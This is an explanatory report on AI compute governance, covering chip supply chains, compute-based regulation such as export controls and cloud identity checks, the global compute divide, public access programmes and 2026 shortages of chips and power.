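# Compute abundance and compute control: can access to AI computing power be widened without losing oversight of AI?

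## What is AI compute, and why can governments use it to control AI?

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the specialised chips that supply it. Over the past few years, governments have begun using it as a policy tool. The United States restricts which countries may buy the most powerful chips, and some laws place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to build. Many governments, universities and development bodies also want these chips, and the electricity to run them, to be cheaper and more widely shared. Some governments want both to control compute and to widen access to it. Whether governments would lose oversight of AI if access widened depends on what makes compute controllable.

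### Chips, clusters and FLOP

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Each of these is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The best-known kind of AI chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was first made to draw images on screens, and researchers began using it to train AI around 2010 to 2012. The H100, from the American chip designer Nvidia, can perform up to about 990 trillion FLOP per second. Analysts use it as a common unit for comparing hardware.

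A cluster is a group of chips networked to work on one task. Clusters sit in data centres, which are warehouses with the power and cooling the chips need. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the growth of AI, counts buildings as one AI data centre if they share an owner or operator and are within about ten kilometres of each other.

Compute serves two purposes, training and inference. Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights). Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

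The size of a training run is its total FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If an H100 chip runs at 30% of its peak speed, which is the paper's assumption, a run of that size takes about 19 million chip-hours. That is more than two thousand years on one chip, or eleven weeks on ten thousand. At the rental price at the time, roughly $5.60 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $100 million.

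Running a model takes far less compute than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. Most proposals for control target training because of this difference. But running models, known as inference, takes a lot of compute in total when a company has around a billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it used roughly half its compute that year for inference and the rest for research and training.

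Developers buy on this scale because larger training runs have consistently produced more capable models. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold rise in thirteen years. Price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, which pushed AI development into large, expensive facilities.

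### From lithography machine to cloud

Nvidia designs its chips with specialised software, but another company manufactures them, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The manufacturer uses light to print the circuits onto silicon wafers, a technique called lithography. For patterns as fine as those on leading AI chips, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can do this. Some analysts think other methods could replace EUV, but much less efficiently.

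Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data fast enough to avoid delays. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one component. Most finished chips go to a few very large companies, most of them cloud providers, which rent computing time to others over the internet. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

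Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. United States authorities consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Step | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
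| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Factories for the most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% together | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips | One firm, 86% | not available |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |

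The supply chain is most concentrated at the chipmaking machines and factories, and less so closer to the customer. Akimitsu's cloud figure covers all cloud services, but ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter, while Chinese companies own just over 5%. Only a few governments therefore have real power over supply. A government without such a company on its territory can inspect the data centres there, but it has little say over who else receives chips.

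ASML's position looks safe for some years. Each of its EUV machines contains more than 100,000 components. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) takes the late 2030s as the starting point for forecasting a commercial Chinese equivalent. The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex recently unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Its performance falls well short of what chipmakers need, as Jo reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026), and experts doubt that China can build a viable machine within the next decade.

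### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is better suited to regulation than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms (the methods and code that turn data into a model) and skilled people. Their reasons are that compute can be detected and measured, that access to it can be denied, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

AI data centres can be detected because they are large. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and cooling equipment on that scale is hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and permits, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. A private group compiled it without any legal power to inspect, which is good evidence that large sites can be detected. However, images do not show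 what the chips are doing or for whom, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats imagery as one of several verification methods.

Compute is excludable, meaning that someone can keep others from using it. A person must own or rent a chip to use it, and whoever holds the chip can shut everyone else out, by cutting its power if necessary. Two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Data and algorithms are not excludable once published, because copies cost almost nothing and nobody can recall them. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Trained models are nearly as hard to contain. Barnett puts the size of the leading open-weight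 models, whose parameters anyone can download, at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Chips are also easy to count, and each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth, so regulators can write rules with numerical thresholds. Nobody has a comparable measure of talent. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers. The narrow supply chain makes chips even easier to count, since a handful of factories could in principle report every AI chip they ship.

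Sastry and colleagues score compute "high" on all four properties, and score data and algorithms no higher than "medium" on any of them. These scores are judgements, not measurements, and several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper for general readers, say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason. The physical facts behind the scores are fairly easy to check, but it is less certain how long they will remain true.

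Sastry and colleagues say compute control works best when a capability takes a lot of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when the work requires a large data centre. All three conditions are weakening. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, and chips are getting cheaper per operation. Distributed training, which links clusters in several places over ordinary networks, may remove the need for a single large site. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will probably still need the most compute, so regulators could continue to oversee the frontier even after older capabilities become cheap. That helps only if the danger lies at the frontier. If a model of some fixed ability is dangerous, falling costs will eventually put it within reach of people whom no regulator is watching. Some specialised models are already within their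 reach. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for compute in governing AI. One is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and running advanced systems. A government could require cloud providers to report large training runs, or set up a register that records every transfer of an AI chip from factory to reseller to data centre. Anyone who wanted to evade the register by making unrecorded chips would need a secret factory near the state of the art, and very few could build one even openly. The register would have to be close to complete. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could be confident that nobody was building dangerous AI in secret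 if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were being used for something else.

Allocation means steering compute towards some users and away from others. Export controls keep chips from rival countries, while public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource give computing time to academics who could not otherwise afford it. Widening access is therefore also a form of compute policy, and it relies on the same power to decide who gets compute.

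Governments can use compute to enforce rules on AI. A cloud provider can cut off a customer who breaks them, much as hosting firms shut down illegal websites. Other proposals would build the rules into the chip, for instance by limiting how many other chips it can link to at high speed, or by requiring a digital licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. Sastry and colleagues call these hardware proposals highly speculative and warn that attackers could hijack a remote off-switch.

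### Scarcity, concentration and traceability

Governments' ability to control AI through compute is often said to depend on scarcity, but the word is used for three conditions that do not always occur together. Compute is scarce in the strict sense when it is expensive or hard to obtain. It is concentrated when few firms or countries make, own or host the chips. It is traceable when the authorities can find out where chips are and who uses them.

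A larger supply of chips can end scarcity while production and ownership remain concentrated. If TSMC doubled its output and chip prices halved, the additional chips would still depend on machines from ASML. Ownership could remain concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the five largest American owners' share of total capacity rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Demand also rose, so this growth in supply did not make compute cheap.

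Compute can also remain traceable when it is abundant. If the price of renting a chip for an hour fell by 90%, the cloud provider would still bill each customer for the hours used, so it would have a record of who used how much. And scarcity does not guarantee traceability. In 2024, while the United States was barring sales of leading Nvidia chips to China, smugglers may have moved more than 100,000 of them there, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites but warns is uncertain.

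The conditions affect one another. If AI chips became cheap enough for thousands of small firms to own clusters, regulators would have to keep track of thousands of owners in a register. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track at the factory than old ones are after their sale, and that a wide spread of hardware might be impossible to reverse. On that view, a government that wants compute to be both abundant and overseen has to start keeping records before it becomes abundant.

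Each control discussed from here on can be judged by which of the three conditions it needs. Export controls forbid sales of a product to certain foreign buyers or make the seller apply for a licence. In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and it has revised the rules several times since. Cloud identity checks, or know-your-customer (KYC) rules, require companies that rent out computing power to establish who their customers are, as banks must. They close a gap in export controls, because a buyer who is barred from importing a chip can often rent one abroad. A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a model or its developer is subject to legal duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one at 10^26 FLOP and required developers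 above it to notify the government and share the results of safety tests.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the same traits that let a state or company control compute also favour hoarding it. Sastry and colleagues concede a version of this in a footnote. A cautious government would prefer chips to stay in countries that can prevent their misuse, but those countries tend to be richer, so the caution falls hardest on poorer countries. Sharing compute conflicts with controlling it because a regulator can most easily watch, and if necessary refuse, a few large owners, while wider access means many owners, some of them small and some in countries with few inspectors.

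## Who lacks compute, and why do many want it spread more widely?

The compute divide is the gap in access to AI computing power between countries, and between large companies and everyone else. Companies rarely publish how many chips they have or where they keep them, so nobody can measure the divide directly. The best-known figure, that only 32 countries host AI data centres, comes from University of Oxford researchers who checked cloud providers' websites to see which chips were for rent.

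### Counting AI data centres

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions, each a set of linked sites near one city. Customers choose the region where their work will run and can see which chips it offers. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used this information to survey the regions of six providers as of October 2023, three American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region. Of 187 regions, 101 had at least one of these chips. Those 101 were spread over 30 countries, but China (27) and the United States (22) had nearly half of them.

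Only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered the newest chip, the H100. Seventeen countries, counting Hong Kong as one, had the H100 or its 2020 predecessor, the A100. The other thirteen had only the V100, from 2017. Lehdonvirta and colleagues used this pattern to sort countries into three categories. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training models, "Compute South" countries host chips more useful for running them, and "Compute Desert" countries, which are most of the world, host no public cloud AI chips. Lehdonvirta told TIME that the names are just an analogy, and they match the Global North and South only loosely. India, for example, had a region with A100s, while Switzerland had only V100s.

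The team repeated the census at the end of 2024 and added three European providers. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) estimate in *AI Compute Sovereignty* that the nine companies make up about 70% of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the companies had 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries (other accounts give 32). Twenty-four of those countries had chips for training, and the other nine had chips only for inference. South Africa was the only African country on the list, and Brazil was the only South American one. Satariano and Mozur also gave the operators' nationality in a 2025 New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished.

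| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies, all of Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Everywhere else | 57 | 0 |

The last row shows zero because all nine providers in the census are American, Chinese or European. Local providers elsewhere may own a meaningful amount of compute that the census did not cover. Still, the columns differ enough that Hawkins and colleagues split "compute sovereignty" into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, who owns the data centres, and who makes the chips inside them. About 33 countries have AI compute on their territory, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also have domestic owners in the census. Nearly everyone depends on Nvidia for chips, including the Chinese cloud companies, which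 used its chips in all but three of their data centres abroad.

The census's main weakness is that it records whether a region offers a type of chip, not how many. A region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with fifty thousand. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, some of them at the cloud companies. None would or could give numbers, but they generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips. Electricity figures support that view. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI-oriented data centres at 13.8 gigawatts worldwide in 2024. The United States had 67% of that capacity, but a fifth of the regions in the second Oxford census. If companies build what they have announced, the American share will reach 73% by 2030. These figures cover only facilities that researchers could identify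 as AI-oriented, so they probably understate the capacity of countries whose operators disclose little.

Both censuses leave out government supercomputers and private clusters such as Meta's. They are also hard to compare. In 2023 the team found V100s for rent in Argentina, Chile and Peru, and a year later it found no AI compute in any of the three countries. The providers may have retired the hardware, or the team may have stopped counting it.

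### Companies and universities

Within rich countries, the widest gap is between companies and universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The wealthiest universities have bought their own clusters, but these are small. Harvard announced a purchase of 384 H100 GPUs in 2023. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, pointed out that Princeton announced 300 the following year, in the same week that Meta announced 350,000.

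Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Allen and Taufer, and Epoch AI identified none from academia. BCG, a consultancy, cites a more recent figure of over 90% from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Yet a single Harvard institute had more computing power than all African-owned facilities in Africa combined, according to a survey of large supercomputers cited in the NZ Herald article. Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI compute capacity, according to Brookings, an American think tank.

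### The arguments for wider access

People want compute spread more widely for several reasons, and some of those reasons call for much more than others.

The economic argument is that countries and firms without compute will miss most of the growth that AI brings. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, argues that a few hubs are capturing most of the gains and that policy has to distribute those gains. Kate Kallot, founder of the Kenyan start-up Amini, told the New York Times that companies without the compute to process data and build models "can't go anywhere". AI companies agree, though they also have a commercial interest in wider access. Chris Lehane of OpenAI named poorly distributed benefits as a risk of the compute divide while describing a programme to adapt OpenAI's products to more countries.

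Political leaders more often speak of self-determination. Lacina Koné, who directs Smart Africa, which coordinates digital policy across the continent, describes the divide as a matter of sovereignty as well as hardware. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, asked why his country should wait for AI from China, the United States, South Korea or Japan when it could have its own. Language is the most concrete part of this argument. The most used chatbots are more accurate in English and Chinese than in other languages, and the Kenyan start-up Qhala is building a model for African languages on machines it rents abroad. Chips alone would not close that gap, because a model also needs text in those languages to learn from. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), recommends support for local-language training data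 as well as a strategy for public-interest compute.

Allen, a professor of mathematics, and Taufer, a professor of high-performance computing, are more concerned with who decides what gets studied. They fear that good ideas will fail because of where a researcher works, and that universities will hire and build only in the few fields with large grants.

A related argument for wider access is that outsiders need compute to check what AI companies say. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems, even where they are formally free to do so. This matters for safety because, without independent checks, the public would have to rely on tests that developers run or help others to run. How much compute independent researchers need depends on the question.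 They can probe a chatbot's behaviour from a laptop, but they need a server full of GPUs to examine the internals of a large open-weight model, and they have to train models to find out how a training method changes a model's behaviour.

The last common argument is that spreading compute would reduce dependence on a few firms and the governments behind them. Lehdonvirta compares countries that produce compute with oil producers, which have had outsized influence because they control a critical resource. Kenya's president was the guest at a White House state dinner in 2024, and several months later the US government left Kenya off a list of countries with open access to advanced chips. Participants in a discussion at Duke University warned that countries relying on others' infrastructure lose bargaining power over price and access. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell "sovereign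 AI" packages to governments worried about this dependence. A Stanford HAI survey of these packages found that they can give a country more control over infrastructure and data, but often replace some dependencies with others.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues add an argument that supporters of compute control could also accept. A state can enforce its rules most easily on data centres inside its borders. The United States can also regulate developers directly because so many are American, and the European Union can set conditions for selling to its large market. A small country can do neither, so hosting compute might give it a way to enforce its rules. If so, spreading compute more widely would let more governments oversee some AI, although each would see a smaller share of it.

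### Public programmes in 2026

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It offers data and tools as well as computing time, and by Allen and Taufer's count it supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Companies provide much of this, and NSF counts more than 25 private partners. TechNews, a Taiwanese technology site, reported in June 2026 that Nvidia gives researchers on the programme at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. Each server has eight GPUs, so that is at least 32 chips, or eight times what a typical academic can use. The arrangement helps researchers a great deal, but it is in tension with the argument for independent scrutiny, because OpenAI and Microsoft are also partners.

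The pilot was due to end in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent (Government Executive, 2026). Early proposals for the NAIRR would have spent $2.25 billion. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (Bruch, 2026). The money pays for management and coordination, and the centre cannot use it to buy infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate NSF programme has $100 million for state and regional hubs, starting with ten, according to Bennet (2026) in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. Argonne National Laboratory has a much larger plan, still at an early stage, for a 100,000-GPU facility that it hopes to build largely with private investment and with Nvidia as a main partner,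 according to Smith (2026) in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*.

The European Union shares supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint venture with its member states. Since 2024 EuroHPC has been adding "AI factories", which combine AI-optimised machines with technical support. It had selected nineteen by the end of 2025, and start-ups and small companies can use them free of charge for innovation projects. In February 2025 the EU outlined plans to invest €200 billion in AI, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. According to Tech Policy Press, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would also sort cloud services into four tiers by how European they are, to keep foreign providers away from sensitive work.

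India mostly subsidises GPU rental. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Private companies supply the GPUs, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 GPUs at an average of 65 rupees an hour, or roughly 75 US cents. The scheme has many more chips than American academics share through the NAIRR, and commercial start-ups can use them.

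Poorer countries have less to spend on compute. Cassava, a company founded by a Zimbabwean billionaire, is investing $500 million in five African data centres and expects them to meet 10% to 20% of the region's demand. The United Nations has no chips to share, but in 2024 its advisory body on AI suggested a global fund that would collect money and donated computing time. Stinckwich and colleagues want a public strategy that covers running models as well as developing them.

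### Is compute what researchers lack?

These programmes assume that a shortage of compute is holding people back. To test this, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in mid-2022 (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024, *Resource Democratization*). The survey drew on lists of about 27,000 US-based authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences and about 3,900 people in technical AI jobs in industry. 410 people completed it and 123 answered part of it, together under 2% of the names on the two lists. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in academia.

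The respondents valued skills and staff more than compute. For their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire someone and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had also dropped or turned down projects more often for lack of data or staff than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they did not have enough compute.

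Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project. This is surprising because companies own many more chips, but Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that the academics may have used cheaper, slower GPUs. Academics were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. The clearest divide was between heavy and light users. Heavy users worried most about future access, especially those in universities.

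The survey is good evidence that an ordinary American AI researcher in 2022 had more pressing problems than compute. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because CSET ran it months before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer academics worked with very large models. It also reached people who had already published or found jobs in AI, and some of them had adapted to the compute they had. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects" that a shortage would not block. Someone who does that will report few blocked projects, even if the shortage determined what they worked on. The survey also covered people in the United States, so it is little guide to Argentina, where Nicolás Wolovick, a computer science professor, told the New York Times that his top students regularly leave for countries where they can get GPUs.

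Studies of published papers are also mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more total computing power tended to publish more papers and more-cited ones. The number of GPUs alone predicted citations only modestly, and some highly cited papers came from institutions with little compute. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) based the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. Neither study can show what researchers would have done with more chips, and well-equipped institutions also tend to attract strong researchers.

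CSET concludes in its summary that compute is not an all-purpose way to advance AI, and that handing out large amounts of it could worsen inequality among researchers. Heavy users are the most likely to apply for more. Allen and Taufer's figures suggest this worry is reasonable. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of the users of NSF's shared national systems and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Survey respondents did want help from the government, but more chose grants (325) than compute (268), probably because a grant can pay for either chips or people.

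### Owning, renting and using

"Access to compute" can mean using a model that someone else trained, renting chips, or owning them. A policy that provides one of these may not help someone who needs another.

Using a finished model is the cheapest option, and it may bring a country much of the economic benefit of AI. In India, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have offered free trials of paid chatbot plans. *Beyond Automation* (2025) argues that such offers do not remove deeper obstacles such as poor broadband and a shortage of modern devices. A chatbot subscriber also cannot control which languages the developer favours or look inside the model. An open-weight model removes those two limits, but only for people with chips to run it on. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, likewise says in his foreword to Stinckwich and colleagues' report that "open" describes a licence,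 not who benefits.

Renting compute is enough for most research and for most companies that build models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that even at the frontier, most developers rent. Renting works less well when the hardware is far away. Qhala's staff in Kenya limit their work to the morning, because data moves faster while American programmers are asleep. A foreign provider can also raise its prices or, if its government insists, end the contract.

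A country that owns its chips doesn't have to rent computing power, but it still depends on Nvidia, and owning chips is expensive. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) calculates that a cluster of 1,024 H100s needs between 1.6 and 2.4 megawatts, depending on the efficiency of the building. In a hot climate, evaporative cooling would consume roughly 20 to 35 million litres of water a year if the cluster ran at full load. The cluster would take about two years to repeat the estimated training run of GPT-4, a model from 2023. It would also need steady electricity, and *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes blackouts as a daily reality in much of West and Central Africa.

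Renting time on chips could therefore meet most of the demand from researchers, start-ups and people building models in neglected languages, and the chips could stay in large data centres whose operators know who their customers are. But renting cannot satisfy a government that wants no foreign company or state to be able to switch off its chips.

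## Are chips and electricity becoming abundant, and for whom?

Universities, start-ups and poorer governments have to buy or rent AI chips in the same market as OpenAI and Google. Manufacturers add much more compute to that market every year, but demand has grown so fast that most chips became more expensive to rent in 2026. The new capacity has also gone mainly to a few American companies.

### The world's stock of AI chips

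Chip designers do not consistently publish their sales, so analysts estimate how many AI chips exist from financial filings, supplier reports and press coverage. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half of them. Because newer chips are much faster than older ones, Epoch AI also converts the total into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the total in H100-equivalents is also about 20 million, and it tripled during 2025.

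A more recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *AI chips* from November 2026, is that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace holds, the world will have roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Shipments are still climbing. Google added just under one million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, out of about 4.5 million from all five designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped two million in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, at the start of the boom, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

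These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges in which the high estimate is usually about twice the low one, and it counts all chips that suppliers have delivered, including any not yet switched on. About 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or nearer 12 million if it takes six. H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic speed, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Using an index that takes these into account, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

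### What compute costs

Buyers get more computation for their money with each generation of chips. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI finds that the 2022 model, the H100, did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Some of the gain came from using less precise numbers, since halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, so they have little left to gain this way.

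Most small users rent, and rents have moved differently.

| What the customer rents | Earlier price per chip-hour | Later price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Newest chips, median | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, median | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) |
| Older chips, median | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) |
| H100 from Amazon, prepaid | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) |
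| H100 from Runpod | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 (October 2026) |
| B200, spot market | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $4.95 (six weeks later) |

The medians come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), which tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. Each median covers the chips on offer that month, so some of the steep rise for the newest group may come from more expensive models joining it. The last three rows avoid this problem because each follows a single product. IntuitionLabs collected the Amazon and Runpod prices from the companies' price lists, and Tunguz reported the prices for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices in the spring of 2026.

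The H100 chip rents for more than it did several years ago, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Rents for an ageing chip normally fall as faster ones appear. A higher hourly rent raises the price of each operation on that chip, but a customer who moves to a newer chip may still pay less per operation because the newer chip does more in an hour. Rents for the oldest chips have dropped by 40%, which helps anyone whose work can run on them.

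### What limits the supply of chips

In 2024 and 2025, the most common obstacle to building more AI compute was a shortage of electricity for data centres. CNAS argues that chip production became the tightest limit in 2026. Much of its evidence comes from statements by executives, and chip sellers have an interest in making chips sound scarce. Rental prices for chips are better evidence, and they also suggest that chips are scarce.

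Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck in 2023. Epoch AI puts TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of that year and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, roughly a fivefold increase. Packaging can still limit individual companies' production. A packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

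The supply of high-bandwidth memory is harder to expand. This memory consists of stacked ordinary memory chips and takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as the standard kind. As makers switch production to it, less memory is left for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expect the smartphone market to shrink by 13% in 2026 as a result. The AI boom may therefore make access more expensive for people who use AI on a cheap phone, even if the chatbot is free. An executive at the memory maker Micron called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects it to last until at least the end of 2027, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The head of SK Hynix, another memory maker, has said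 it could continue until 2030.

The processors themselves have also become scarce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips other than Huawei used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. They could get more processors by outbidding phone makers for space in TSMC's factories, but that has become much harder on the production lines that make the newest AI chips. In early 2025 TSMC was using about 70% of these lines' capacity. By the end of the year it was running them at or above their planned limit, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have booked the next generation of production through 2028.

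A new factory takes two to four years or more to build, and chipmakers have been reluctant to build them. They overbuilt after the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders. Similar gluts reduced the number of large memory makers from more than twenty in the 1990s to three. According to CNAS, TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off the boom. They are now spending much more, but the new factories will not relieve the shortage for some time.

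### What limits the supply of power

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres worldwide can draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. It calculates this from the maximum power of every chip sold, plus an allowance for cooling and other equipment, so actual consumption is lower when chips are idle. The IEA instead estimates the electricity used by all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Its estimate for 2025 is 485 terawatt-hours, and it projects 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025.

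The computation that chips do per watt and per dollar is growing by about 40% a year. A dollar spent on new chips therefore buys hardware that needs about as much power as before, and power demand grows with spending. Five American technology companies plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure.

Utilities cannot connect sites at that speed. The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity that developers plan to build by 2030. Some American developers want to generate their own electricity from gas, but turbines are also in short supply, and orders for them rose 70% in 2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, reports waits of about five years for turbines and two to three years for transformers, which change the supply's voltage. It also reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of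 on-site power but are building only 5.6.

| Limit | What money can do | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Add production lines | Capacity rose about fivefold in two years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Outbid phone and computer makers, build factories | Shortage likely until at least the end of 2027 |
| Advanced processors | Outbid other customers, build factories | Two to four years for a factory |
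| Turbines and transformers | Secure an early place in the queue | About five years for turbines, two to three for transformers |
| Grid connections | Pay for new lines and plants, though permits and local consent also matter | Depends on the site |

A rich buyer can often get around these limits by taking supply from someone else, though this does not add to the total. It does not always work, because some memory and processor capacity is committed under long-term contracts and cannot be bought at any price.

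### Who gets the new capacity

Before the current shortage, companies were already overtaking governments and universities, which had owned many of the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the total performance of the large AI clusters in its dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The United States held about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so these shares are approximate, especially for countries whose companies disclose little.

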